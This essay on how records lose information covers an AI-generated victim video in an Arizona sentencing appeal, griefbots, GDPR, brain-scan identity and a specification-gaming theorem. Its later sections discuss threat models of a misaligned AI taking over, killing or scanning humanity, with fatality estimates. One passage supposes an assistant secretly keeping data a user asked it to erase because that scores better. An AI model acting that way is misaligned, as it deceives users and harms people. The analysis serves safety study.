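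The evidence for the script was indirect. Wales knew her brother well, and told Kim that his mantra was to love God and love others. Prosecutors later argued that the video was also consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read in court. That text is a better record of Pelkey's views because the words are his own. But he wrote it before Horcasitas killed him, so it isn't evidence of what he would have said to Horcasitas afterwards.

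Wales wrote a message of forgiveness although she did not feel that forgiveness herself, which suggests that she was trying to represent her brother and not just herself. She also had her own aim of swaying the judge, as she told Gault (2026) in *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*.

### What the judge was told

The video came last, after family and friends had spoken. The figure in it began by introducing itself as "a version of Chris Pelkey recreated through AI" that used his picture and voice profile. It later told Horcasitas that in another life they "probably could have been friends", and said it believed in forgiveness. It did not ask for any particular sentence.

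Horcasitas's appeal lawyer, Kristen Reller, argued that the video didn't disclose who had written the words, according to an Associated Press report in The Akron Legal News. The state and the family replied that the video was clearly credited as the sister's work, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

Nobody objected at the hearing. Prosecutors have since said they had expected the family to speak but did not know what form the statements would take. The family's lawyers maintain that Arizona law doesn't require victims to disclose their statements in advance.

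The judge, Todd Lang, said that he "loved that AI". He told the family that they had allowed Pelkey to speak from his heart, "as you saw it", which acknowledges that the view of Pelkey was theirs. But he also said that Pelkey's "obvious forgiveness" felt genuine, and added, "I didn't hear him asking for the maximum sentence." Lang knew that the video was artificial, but in those remarks he evidently still attributed the script to Pelkey.

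Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals docket for *State v. Horcasitas* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026) explains that this was the longest term available because the state had alleged no aggravating factors. Prosecutors had asked for nine years and the defence for seven. However, Law360's *AI Video Pushes Boundaries Of Victim Impact Statements* notes that Lang let Horcasitas serve a separate sentence of more than two years at the same time. Prosecutors had wanted consecutive sentences, so his total prison time would have been shorter than they requested. The length of the sentence therefore doesn't show whether the video made Lang harsher or more lenient.

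### Why the appeals court rejected the video

On 30 September 2026, three appeals judges upheld the conviction but ordered a new sentencing. They compared the video with photographs of a murdered police officer's children at his grave, from an earlier Arizona case. Those photographs had come close to the limit of what a sentencing judge may consider, but they recorded a real event, while the video showed thoughts "created from the imaginings of the victim's sister".

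The judges wrote that the video "erases the interpretive distance" between what Pelkey's family believed he would have said and Pelkey's own voice. According to Brown's (2026) summary of the result in *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*, the real footage was permissible, but the artificial statements were unreliable because the video attributed them to Pelkey, and disclosing that it was artificial did not solve this. The AI figure had also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, an error the judges thought no disclaimer could correct.

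They were less certain about the harm. They could not establish precisely how the video had affected the sentence, although they had "no question it played a role". A message of forgiveness may help the defendant, but it can also make the killing seem worse by presenting the victim as warm and forgiving. Prosecutors had argued that Lang did not consider the video when he chose the sentence.

The new hearing had no date when Gault reported on the ruling in October. Wales said she was prepared to read the script aloud herself. If she does, Lang, who is due to pass sentence again, would hear the same words from the person who wrote them. The court's objection is mostly about where the words come from, since Wales's reading would make it obvious whose belief they express.

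### Simulations that the dead cannot correct

Some experts saw little wrong with the video in 2025. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, told Kim that statements that truly try to represent a dead victim's voice were probably the "least objectionable" use of AI to create false videos. Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo saw no major legal or ethical problem, partly because a judge rather than a jury would watch it, though Lang's remarks weaken that reason.

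Another suggestion, reported by KVIA, a Texas television station, came from Paul Grimm, a former federal judge. Grimm wanted opposing lawyers to see AI-generated material early enough to object before anyone showed it in court. This would have given Horcasitas's lawyer time to question the script, but the lawyer still could not have asked Pelkey whether it was right.

Private simulations of the dead raise the same difficulty, but with no judge or opposing lawyer involved. Startups now build them from e-mails, photographs and voice recordings, according to CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones*. SmarterArticles' *The Dead Did Not Say That* (2026) describes a Fudan University study in Shanghai of 26 people who had talked to such simulations for at least a month. One woman built a chatbot of her grandmother from her own memories of the grandmother's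 speech, habits and stories. When she showed it a photograph, the chatbot replied that it had been windy that day and that the woman had wrapped her scarf around her grandmother's neck.

The woman could not tell whether she had forgotten this or the chatbot had invented it. Helena Ward, a philosopher at Oxford, calls the effect "mnemonic distortion" in a paper from November 2026. It is especially hard to correct because the record came from the granddaughter's memory, which was also the main thing she could check it against. If she came to remember the scarf, the chatbot would seem more accurate.

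Users may not be looking for accuracy, however. *AI 'ghosts' can comfort mourners* (Hulick, 2026) reports on a small study suggesting that emotional fit may matter more than perfect accuracy in making chatbots that imitate the dead feel real. If distortion is measured by emotional fit, an invented memory in the right tone of voice does not count as distortion. That standard may be acceptable to someone who wants comfort and knows that the details are unreliable, but it is a poor one for a family history and a worse one for a court.

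### Consent, disclosure and retirement

Tomasz Hollanek and Katarzyna Nowaczyk-Basińska (2024) make the best-known proposals for governing such systems in *Griefbots, Deadbots, Postmortem Avatars*. They distinguish the data donor, whose traces go into the simulation, from the data recipient, who holds those traces after the death, and the service interactant, who talks to the result. In Arizona, Pelkey was the donor and Wales the recipient. The people in the courtroom most resemble interactants, although they could only watch.

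Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska recommend that developers get consent from both the person being simulated and the people who will interact with the simulation, tell users clearly that they are dealing with an AI, restrict access to adults, and provide a dignified way to retire a simulation. One of their invented cases shows why the simulated person's consent isn't enough. An elderly parent secretly pays for a twenty-year subscription to a simulation, hoping to comfort the family. After the parent dies, one of the adult children doesn't want the messages that keep arriving, but the contract doesn't let the family stop them.

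Consent also has to cover more than a likeness. While her family was making the video, Wales went into a closet and recorded nine minutes of herself talking and laughing, in case her relatives ever needed clear audio of her. The recording would help anyone recreate her voice, but it contains no instructions about what they may make the voice say. A person could give narrower permission, for example by allowing a simulation to read their letters aloud but never to address a court. Even if Pelkey had agreed in life to a simulation, Wales would still have written the script, so his consent would not have answered the appeals judges' objection.

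Lang's response shows that disclosure has a similar limit. Viewers who are told only that a video is artificial still don't know which parts rest on evidence. A more useful notice for the Pelkey video would have said that his sister wrote every word and that he had left no statement about his killer. This probably wouldn't have satisfied the appeals judges, given what they wrote about disclaimers, but their ruling concerned a criminal sentence and doesn't settle what families may do at home.

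The dead can't withdraw their consent, so someone else must have the authority to retire a simulation of them. The donor could set an end date or name a person who may shut the simulation down. Relatives may still disagree. A video that has spread online, as Pelkey's has, is also much harder to retire than a chatbot on one company's servers.

### Losses that people want

Living people may also want information about themselves deleted. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives them some power to require this. It applies to personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable living person.

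The data minimisation rule requires personal data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary for the purpose of holding them. A housing office may need to know that a resident requires step-free access, but probably not the diagnosis behind it. An archivist with a preservation objective also starts from a purpose, but asks what must survive to serve it, whereas data minimisation requires the office to leave out whatever the purpose doesn't need.

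The accuracy rule requires organisations to keep personal data correct and, where necessary, up to date. They must take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data, and people can ask them to fill in a record whose gaps make it misleading. If an assistant's memory recorded a passing cough as a persistent one, the user could ask for a correction.

Accuracy also depends on purpose. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's written exam answers are personal data, but that the candidate can't use the right to correction to fix wrong answers. The script is meant to record what the candidate knew that day, so wrong answers don't make it inaccurate. It would be inaccurate if someone had mixed up the papers and credited the candidate with another person's answers. The Pelkey video has a similar fault, since it presented his sister's words as his.

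The right to erasure lets people have their data deleted if, for example, the organisation no longer needs the data, or if they withdraw the consent it relied on and it has no other legal ground to keep the data. Exceptions include freedom of expression, legal obligations, legal claims, and public-interest archiving that deletion would seriously impair.

None of these rights protects the dead, because under the GDPR's preamble the regulation does not apply to their data. Member states can make their own rules. Denmark extends protection for ten years after death, and France lets people leave instructions for their data. Elsewhere in the EU, someone who could have demanded the correction of a false statement by their digital twin may lose that protection when they die and can no longer object in person. Living people who appear in a dead person's messages keep their own rights.

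A rule against losing information about people can therefore conflict with what those people want. Suppose developers penalise an assistant each time it loses a fact about a user. If Maria, the nurse in the earlier example, asks it to forget an old bankruptcy, it will score better by secretly keeping a copy than by complying. The assistant might also need to keep a brief note of her request so that it doesn't store the fact again the next time she mentions money.

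Letting people delete anything about themselves would cause a different problem, because one record often describes several people. The father in the 1992 social-work assessment might want the council to erase the draft that says he "hit" his son, but the son might need that draft to find out what happened to him.

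## Humans kept as brain scans by a powerful AI

A digital twin of Maria can be badly inaccurate without affecting Maria herself, but some writers on AI risk have discussed a future in which the record would replace the person. Suppose an AI far more capable than any human takes control of the world. It mainly pursues resources, but it also cares slightly about humans, or expects to meet someone who will trade for them. It scans every human brain, stores the scans, and then takes the Earth apart for materials. Nobody on Earth survives.

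People who take this scenario seriously disagree about whether the AI would have preserved humanity or killed everyone. The scenario is speculative, and there is no direct experimental evidence about it. But the earlier problem with the instruction "preserve people" is most serious here, because people could die if the distortion measure is poor.

### Why an indifferent AI might kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, considers an AI that is completely indifferent to humans. Soares argues that the AI would harvest the energy in living things as long as this yielded more energy than it took. Even if the AI used only the sun's energy, everyone would still die, because the Earth would freeze once the AI enclosed the sun to capture its light. Humans might also build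 a rival superintelligence, and Soares thinks that killing them would be easier than guarding against this.

Soares thinks trade wouldn't protect people either, because a sufficiently capable AI could rearrange their atoms into a better trading partner. He compares humans to horses, whose numbers fell sharply after the invention of the car. The remaining horses are kept because some people like having them around. Humans would likewise depend on the AI's goodwill, and he thinks making an AI care even a tiny bit about them is almost as hard as the whole problem of giving it the right goals.

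Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that Soares had ignored how much the AI would gain by killing humans. Christiano guessed that the gain would be between a trillionth and a billionth of the AI's eventual resources. Most of this would come from expanding faster, since the AI wouldn't have to keep the Earth habitable, but he thought the time saved would be closer to a month than a year. He estimated that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that on things such as protecting the environment or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist.

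When preserving humans takes so few resources, even a very weak preference about them could decide what happens to them. Christiano thought that preferences form in messy ways, and that nobody had a convincing reason to be confident that an AI would have no such preference. Still, he put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50%. AIs at war with each other might need to grow as fast as possible, a weaker AI might have to kill people to win, and some AIs might have another use for the Earth.

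Soares agreed that an AI might plausibly save people's "brain-states" and sell them to aliens. But people usually ask why the AI wouldn't leave them alone, trade with them or care about them in particular, and he didn't think this possibility answered that question.

### Weak caring and the facsimile

Soares also thought it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans. But such an AI might build an optimised facsimile of humanity instead of keeping the people who already exist, which he counted as killing them. He compared the AI to people who decide to preserve the environment. They might also want to end the suffering of wild animals or adjust nature to their own tastes, and would then end up with something other than the environment they started with.

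Suppose the AI values cheerful conversation among humanlike beings. Maria provides some, but she also works nights, gets tired and complains about landlords. The AI could produce far more cheerful conversation by replacing her with beings designed for it. A commenter on a later essay expected something similar, that an AI with some leftover concern for humans would fill its computers with low-fidelity people who praise its work around the clock.

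A facsimile is a different failure from a poor scan because the AI needs no information about Maria to build it. An AI that makes a poor scan of her is at least trying to keep her. An AI that builds a facsimile is like the image decoder that ignores its input but still scores perfectly on realism.

Much therefore depends on whether an AI would care about particular people or only about a type of being. Another commenter on Soares's essay suggested that an AI trained on human culture might learn to respect the boundaries of beings that already exist. Such an AI might have no wish to create humans, but it would leave Maria alone because she already exists, and replacing her with a happier version would not satisfy it. Others in the discussion doubted that this concern would survive, since a goal that supports human welfare when a modest AI pursues it could stop doing so when a much more capable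 AI pursues it harder.

Soares's analogy doesn't settle this, since people who value a forest sometimes redesign it and sometimes put a fence around it. Christiano's figures show that keeping people would take few resources, but an AI that wants a facsimile has no reason to use even those on the originals.

### The price of Earth, bodies and uploads

Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, compares the resources an AI would need to keep people in different forms, as shares of all the resources it could eventually reach in space. The figures are rough guesses, since Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative.

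| What the AI keeps | Share of its eventual resources |
|---|---|
| The Earth, without catastrophic environmental damage | Probably less than a billionth |
| Living humans, perhaps in shelters | Less than preserving the Earth |
| Humans as uploads only | Perhaps a trillionth, or less |

An upload is a running emulation of a particular person's brain. Greenblatt doesn't estimate the resources needed to keep scans that nobody runs, but they should need no more than uploads do, because they require storage but no computation.

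An AI might choose uploads or scans because of its resource limit or its distortion measure. If it would give up at most one part in 100 billion of its resources for humans, that would be enough for uploads by Greenblatt's estimate, but perhaps not for a habitable Earth. If its distortion measure doesn't count the loss of a body, then an upload is as good as a living person and takes fewer resources, so the AI will choose uploads however much it could give up. If the measure also doesn't count a person's never waking up, the AI will choose stored scans. Greenblatt doesn't describe the choice in these terms, but it works like the housing register, where the record kept is the one that satisfies the measure with the fewest resources.

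Some people who have debated the scenario think the budget would rarely matter. Every option would take so few resources that an AI willing to keep scans should usually be willing to keep people alive too, especially if people make it clear that they would prefer this. If that is right, the distortion measure matters much more than the budget.

Another objection is that an AI that cares slightly about people might not give them even a small share of its resources. A commenter on the forum version of Greenblatt's notes pointed out that a billionth of the reachable universe could still be a whole galaxy. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 doesn't spend 1% of the fruit budget on apples, but just buys peaches. Similarly, suppose an AI gets value v from a preserved Earth and value g from each extra galaxy, and preserving the Earth means giving up one galaxy. It will preserve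 the Earth only if v is greater than g, however many other galaxies it owns.

Another commenter uses invented numbers to show how this could go wrong. Suppose the AI loses one point for each human it kills and gains 1,000 points for each star it uses. It would give up at most 8 million stars to avoid killing 8 billion people. That is far more than one solar system, but our galaxy has about 100 billion stars. If keeping people alive required giving up the whole galaxy, this AI would kill them all, even though it counts each death as a loss.

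Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he meant being willing to give up roughly a billionth to a trillionth of one's resources. He accepted that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter might not care in this way. But he thought this kind of kindness was fairly natural, because even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy. Other participants doubted that a superintelligence would share this human tendency. Their objection has some merit, because the small share of resources needed to spare people protects them only if the AI's values take that smallness into account.

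### How many people would die

Greenblatt estimated that if misaligned AIs took over, about 50% of the people then alive would die on average, and that there would be a 25% chance of human extinction. The extinction figure combines three causes. He gave a 15% chance that industrial expansion would kill everyone, about 4% that an AI would do so because it actively wanted to, and about 5% that the takeover itself would. In the other 75% of cases, he expected about 35% of people to die. The average share of people killed is then

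0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51.

The result depends heavily on Greenblatt's guess of an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive. The commenter who invented the numbers for stars accepted the argument's structure but put this chance at no more than 10% to 15%. Since Greenblatt expects an all-powerful AI with no such motive to kill everyone, that change alone would make extinction the most likely outcome.

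The figures also depend on what counts as death. Under a footnote's definition, uploading someone is death only if they didn't consent and "wouldn't be fine with this on reflection". Changing people against their will into someone extremely different also counts, for example by rewiring their brains so that they approve of the AI. Extinction means that the takeover leaves every human dead, by this definition, within 300 years.

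An invented case shows how much the definition can matter. Suppose an AI takes over a world of 100 people:

- 20 live on in shelters
- 40 become running uploads without being asked, and 25 of them would accept this on reflection
- 30 become scans that nobody ever runs
- 10 die and leave no scan

| Who counts as dead | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Anyone whose body has died | 80 |
| The same, except uploads who would accept it on reflection (Greenblatt's rule) | 55 |
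| Anyone who is neither alive in a body nor running as an upload | 40 |
| Anyone whose memory and personality nobody could recover, even in principle | 10 |

Greenblatt's footnote mentions only uploads, so the table assumes that he would count as dead the 30 people whose scans are never run. It also assumes that every scan is good enough to recover the person. If the AI had scanned all 100 people and run none of the scans, humanity would be extinct under the first three rules, but nobody would have died under the last one.

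Greenblatt gives no separate probability for uploads, so readers can't recalculate the 50% under another definition. In a later discussion, he thought that treating uploads differently would barely change his numbers, because keeping people physically alive would take so few extra resources. The definition matters most to anyone who expects people to survive mainly as scans.

A comment on Soares's essay gives another set of rough estimates, which do not count it as killing if the AI preserves everyone's brains and "then revives people later". This makes clear that a temporary pause is not killing, but not how to count people whom the AI preserves and never revives.

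It can also be hard to tell what someone would accept on reflection. Suppose the AI is about to make the Earth uninhabitable and offers Maria a choice between a cramped shelter and a comfortable life as an upload. She might well choose the upload, though she would never have considered it if the AI had left the Earth alone. Her choice is some evidence that she prefers the upload to the shelter, but weak evidence that she accepts what the AI has done.

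### Whether the public would call it survival

One commenter on Soares's essay argued that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so it would be misleading to tell them an AI would almost certainly kill them if it might well keep them alive. Soares disagreed, saying that every plausible future he saw for humanity after an AI takeover involved something he counted "pretty squarely" as death, even if aliens later restored people from stored data. He added that most people say they believe in an afterlife but still warn their friends about lethal dangers without mentioning it.

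One argument is that most reasonable people would regard being kept as a brain scan as equivalent to being killed, or as worse if whoever held the scan could run it and mistreat the person. They would think it nitpicking to insist on the difference. The reply was that "everyone will be killed" and "everyone will be killed, or worse" are different claims, and that people who predict survival often have in mind humans living decent lives, perhaps with a solar system of their own. One participant expected an average person to find being stored as files on a hard drive far more alarming than living an ordinary life under AI surveillance.

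Everyone in these exchanges was guessing about what the public thinks. One person suggested a poll, but nobody cited any results. People's answers would probably depend on the wording of the question, since "a computer stores a scan of your brain" and "you wake up in a comfortable simulated house" could both describe what happens to the same scan.

### Information-theoretic death

To preserve Maria in any sense, a scan has to contain whatever makes her memories and personality what they are. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle proposed a test for this in *The technical feasibility of cryonics* (1992), a paper on whether future medicine could repair people frozen near death. Under his information-theoretic criterion, people are dead only if damage to the brain structures that encode memory and personality has made that information impossible to recover, even in principle.

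In *Information-Theoretic Death*, Merkle compares a person to a computer that falls from a seventh-floor window. The computer stops working, but its data are still on the disk, and with enough effort someone could repair it. Cremation, by contrast, destroys the information itself. A person can therefore be dead by current medical standards but not by Merkle's.

Merkle extends the idea from brains to descriptions of brains. A brain is a physical object of limited size, so enough bits can describe it completely. He concludes that a digital description could fully capture a mind, "much as any piece of music can be described by an MP3 file", or a picture by a JPG.

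Those examples are awkward because both formats are usually lossy, and engineers know more about what listeners and viewers won't notice than anyone knows about what a mind can lose. Merkle also says that capturing someone's memory and personality would take vastly fewer bits than a perfect physical description. That seems likely, but anyone who makes the shorter description has to decide which features of the brain to leave out.

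*Defining Death*, a guide to brain preservation, suggests a variant definition of death as the irreversible loss of the information in a person's brain "that they value". This makes each person the judge of what may be lost. A pianist might consider a scan a failure if it lacked the ability to play, while someone else might be glad to lose the memory of an assault. But a person can't easily list everything they value in advance, and an AI that scanned people without asking them would have to guess.

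### What neuroscientists think memory depends on

Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, asked 312 neuroscientists how the brain stores long-term memories. About 70% agreed that it does so mainly through the pattern and strength of connections between neurons, rather than through molecular details. A scan might capture these connections, but the neuroscientists didn't agree on how detailed it would have to be. Most thought it could ignore the atomic details of molecules. Most also thought it would have to record structures about 500 nanometres across, and at least some of the types and positions of individual molecules. They didn't clearly agree on what mattered between those limits.

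Only 46% agreed that someone could, in principle, read a specific memory from a complete static map of a brain, including its molecules, and 32% disagreed. When the researchers asked what else might be necessary, the most common answer, from 47%, was a recording of how brain activity changes over time.

The survey then asked about a brain preserved under ideal conditions with chemical fixatives and extreme cold. The researchers chose this method because scientists think it keeps the brain's fine structure with very little distortion.

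| What might be possible in theory | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decoding at least some long-term memories from the preserved brain | 41% |
| Building an emulation with the original's long-term memories, using the brain and general data about its species | 40% |
| The same, with earlier recordings of that individual's own brain cells | 62% |

The median answer was 41%, with one cluster of answers around 10% and another around 75%. The median was 30% among scientists who specialise in memory traces and 50% among the rest, but the difference could be due to chance.

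Fewer than one in eight of the specialists and one in thirteen of the others responded, and some called their own answers speculation. One of the survey's three authors works for the European Biostasis Foundation, which works on preserving people for possible revival, though the invitation described it only as a survey about the neuroscience of memory. The results are good evidence that the question is open, but they give little support to any particular probability.

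Other findings support the idea that lasting memories don't need continuous brain activity. *Structural brain preservation*, a review of methods for preserving brains, points out that surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and they wake with their long-term memories and personalities largely unaffected. Short-term memory probably depends on more fragile states, so a scan might lose whatever Maria was thinking about just before the AI made it.

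Cold also makes scanning harder. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues describe experiments in which dendritic spines, the tiny outgrowths where many neurons receive signals, disappeared from cooled brain cells and returned to the same places when the cells were rewarmed. The information needed to restore them must have survived somewhere else. A scan of the cooled tissue that recorded only visible spines would have missed the ones the living cells could still grow back.

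In one experiment, roundworms that researchers froze and revived kept behaviour they had learned before freezing. *Extending biostasis to pregnancy* (2026), co-written by one of those researchers, says that nobody has independently replicated the result. A roundworm has about 300 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human. The researchers also revived the worms' original bodies, so the experiment didn't test whether a description of a worm would be enough to preserve what it had learned.

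Neuroscientists don't all mean the same thing by a stored memory. According to The Transmitter's *What makes memories last*, molecular neuroscientists tend to think of particular connections that learning has strengthened, while systems neuroscientists think of information that whole circuits compute. An AI that relied on the molecular account might look for Maria's memory of her mother in a set of connections and miss something that only the activity of a larger circuit would reveal.

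### From a stored scan to a running upload

A scan is data and does nothing by itself. To turn Maria's scan into an upload, the AI would have to identify the cells and connections in it, work out how each kind of cell behaves, and run the resulting model on a computer. It would also have to give the model a body and surroundings, real or simulated. A programmer writing an emulator for an old computer can work from that computer's exact specification, but nobody has one for a brain. The lack of a specification could matter a good deal, because the surveyed scientists thought a successful emulation would be much more likely with recordings of the individual's own cells.

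Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention a model of a fruit fly's whole brain that other researchers built from images of preserved slices. The model partly reproduced the fly's natural feeding behaviour. Feeding is an instinct that flies share, so the model could do this without preserving anything a particular fly had learned. The median participant in the 2024 survey expected the first human emulation around 2125. That forecast is weak evidence about the hypothetical, in which an AI far more capable than today's scientists would do the work.

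In the survey, a whole brain emulation means a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure so closely that the two behave indistinguishably. This standard is much stricter than the one for Maria's digital twin, which only has to give similar answers, but meeting it doesn't settle whether the emulation has any experiences.

Under Merkle's criterion, a good scan would keep Maria from being dead even if it sat in storage for a billion years and nobody ever ran it. A patient whose brain activity has stopped during surgery isn't dead either, but the surgeons expect to wake the patient, and almost everything that matters to the patient depends on waking up. If the surgeons kept the patient cold forever, the family would take little comfort in knowing that revival remained possible in principle. Merkle's criterion is useful for deciding whether to give up on someone, but it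 doesn't show that an AI has done enough for people by storing them.

### Whether the upload would be Maria

Suppose the AI does run the scan, and the person who wakes remembers Maria's life and behaves exactly as she would. Philosophers have argued about similar cases for decades. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit imagines a machine that records the state of every cell in his body while destroying it. A second machine, on Mars, then builds a perfect copy from organic materials. Some people would regard this as a fast way to travel, while others would say that Parfit dies and a replica is made.

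Derek Parfit thought that people are wrong to worry about whether the person on Mars is "really" the original. Once they know exactly what will happen to the body and the mind, there is no further fact to discover. Most of what matters, in his view, is the psychological links of memory, intention and character between a person at one time and a person later, and the overlapping chains that these links form. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concluded that being destroyed and replicated is "about as good as ordinary survival". Parfit (1987) accepted the theory behind this conclusion but admitted that he would find it hard to believe in his own case.

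One of his arguments uses a series of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of someone's cells with exact duplicates. The same person wakes up if they replace no cells, but many people would say that only a replica wakes up if they replace them all. Somewhere in between, a few cells would then have to make the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe. Nobody could find the dividing line by experiment, because whoever woke up would always believe they were the original. For the same reason, an AI couldn't find out whether it had saved Maria by asking her upload.

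Parfit then argues that if being the same person consists only of certain facts about bodies and minds, only those facts can matter. Mark Johnston, another philosopher, replied that these facts can matter because together they make up identity. Parfit answered that this treats language as more important than reality. His answer is persuasive in one of his own examples, in which surgeons move a paralysed man's head to the healthy body of his identical twin. It is less persuasive for a scan, because the man with the new body still has his own brain. Someone who objects to losing their brain may be objecting to the kind of physical fact that Parfit says can matter.

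In *The Terminus of the Self*, Max More, a supporter of cryonics, says that the psychological view of identity expresses essentially the same idea as the informational view associated with Merkle. But the two views differ over a scan that is never run. The information exists, but no later person has Maria's memories and intentions, so she has none of the psychological continuity that Parfit thought mattered. Parfit's theory therefore offers some support for uploads that are run, but almost none for an archive of scans.

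Even that support is limited, because Parfit's replica has a living body like his own, whereas an upload runs on a computer and might have no experiences. Parfit regarded consciousness as a question about facts, not words. He wrote that there must be a real difference between a strange creature feeling great pain and feeling nothing. Somebody could therefore accept everything Parfit says about identity and still refuse to become an upload because they doubt it would feel anything.

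Parfit's view also makes survival partly a matter of degree, which suits lossy records better than Merkle's yes-or-no test. If a scan lost a tenth of Maria's memories, her upload would have somewhat weaker connections to her, as Maria may have to the child she was at six. No particular percentage of lost memories would mark her death. A percentage would also be a poor measure of the loss, since losing a memory of her mother would matter more than losing a memory of a bus timetable.

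### Bodies and animals

On other theories, no scan could save Maria, however accurate it was. A simple version holds that people exist only as long as their bodies do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* describes animalism, the view that each human person is a biological organism. Most animalists think an organism continues through physical processes, such as those that link an adult to a foetus with no memories or thoughts. Copying information from Maria's brain wouldn't move the organism. If the AI destroyed her body, she would be dead, and the upload would be someone new who mistakenly believed she was Maria.

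The best-known argument for animalism starts with the organism sitting in Maria's chair. It has a healthy human brain, so it presumably thinks. If Maria is something other than this organism, there are two thinkers in the chair, and it's unclear how she could know which one she is. According to animalism, Maria is the organism, so there is only one thinker.

The main difficulty for animalism is brain transplants. If surgeons moved Maria's brain to another body, the person who woke there would remember her life, and most people feel that this person would be Maria. Animalism usually implies that Maria stayed behind, without a brain. Animalists generally admit that this counts against their view but think the alternatives are worse.

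According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who have written about personal identity since the early twentieth century have favoured some psychological theory. But they disagree about whether someone could survive by having their mental states copied into a different brain, and some require the same brain to carry the psychology forward. Their support for psychological theories therefore doesn't show that most of them would count a scan as survival.

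Copying raises a further problem. If an AI sold Maria's scan to two buyers and each ran it, two people would have equally good claims to be her, but one person can't be identical to two. On many psychological theories, someone survives only if they have a single successor. Maria would then survive one sale but not two, even though the second buyer did nothing to the first upload. Another proposal is that two people had shared Maria's body all along and the sale merely separated them. Parfit thought cases like this showed why identity isn't what matters, since Maria would have no reason to want one upload destroyed so that the other could count as her.

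Greenblatt's definition depends on what each person would accept on reflection, so it doesn't require choosing between these theories. Suppose Maria comes to agree with Parfit and expects her upload to be conscious, while her brother is convinced that he is his body. If an AI uploaded both equally well without asking, then by this definition it would have killed her brother but not Maria.

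## What the cases share, and how a specification could forbid a loss

An AI that kept Maria only as a scan would itself judge whether the scan was good enough. In the other cases, people judged the record or used a test or formula, and these checks usually could not detect what was missing.

| Case | What was kept | Who or what judged it | What was lost | Could the judge detect the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
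| Assistant's memory | Notes on past chats | Test questions about the user | Facts that no question touched | No |
| Archived e-mail | A core set of properties | A checklist | The line through a struck-out word, the date of sending | Only if the checklist included it |
| Converted assessment | A PDF | A curator's three checks | A manager's revision | No |
| Compressed face | A very small file | Pixel error | Skin, hair and eye type | Hardly |
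| Digital twin | An interview or survey answers | Share of answers matched | Views that set the person apart | Hardly |
| Compacted session | A summary | Task score | The user's restrictions | No |
| Public consultation | A few statements | Councillors | Views of small groups | Only by reading the comments |
| Pelkey video | His face, voice and some real footage | A sentencing judge | The line between his words and his sister's | He knew it was artificial but couldn't check the words |
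| Brain scans | A scan of everyone | The AI that made them | Bodies, and the rest of people's lives | Yes, but its measure might not count it |

The pattern in the last column is inferred from the cases, and none of the studies tested it. Researchers who found a loss had usually added a measurement that the system was not built to do well on. They ran classifiers for facial features, listed users' restrictions and looked for them in the summaries, or compared twins with people one question at a time. A developer can do the same without knowing in advance what has been lost.

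Giving the AI more information wouldn't help with the brain scans, though, because it would already know that it had destroyed everyone's body. Its value specification would have to count that destruction as a loss.

### Why an omitted value tends to disappear

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a mathematical reason to expect losses of this kind. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world but gives an AI a score that depends on only some of them. The amounts of the attributes are s = (s₁, …, s_L), and the person values the result at U(s). More of any attribute is better, but all of them use up a shared resource, so the AI can't increase them all forever. Each attribute i also has a minimum, bᵢ.

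Suppose the AI keeps improving the score until the world settles in a final state, s\*. The theorem is that

s\*ₖ = bₖ for every attribute k that the score leaves out.

The proof is that if an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it a little and use the freed resource to increase an attribute in the score. The score would rise, so the AI would not have finished optimizing.

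Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call this result unsurprising and point out that the final state need not be bad. They prove separately, under stronger conditions, that the person's utility can fall below any given level. Roughly, those conditions are that any extreme change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, and that at least one omitted attribute can fall very far.

Their own example is a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care equally about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community, but they put only the first two into the score because these are easier to measure. The total value rises at first, then levels off and falls as the system sacrifices more and more diversity and well-being. The same happens with any other pair of attributes in the score. *Consequentialist Objectives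 and Catastrophe* (2026) groups the paper with other work on limiting how hard a system optimises. The example shows why such limits are attractive, since a system that stopped early would have done some good.

### Twelve units of storage

Suppose an assistant has 12 units of storage for what it knows about Maria. It can use them for her style of writing, her opinions, and her refusals, meaning the things she has told it not to do. The true value of the record is

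√style + √opinions + √refusals,

so the first unit of each kind is worth more than the tenth. The assistant's score leaves out the last term.

| How the assistant divides the storage | Style | Opinions | Refusals | Its score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| To maximise its score | 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| The same, with at least 2 units for refusals | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 | 5.9 |

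As the score rises from 4.0 to 4.9, the record's value to Maria falls from 6.0 to 4.9. Requiring at least 2 units for refusals, half the ideal amount, recovers about 90% of the loss, and requiring at least 1 recovers about 70%. Whoever writes the specification therefore needs to know that refusals matter, but not exactly how much.

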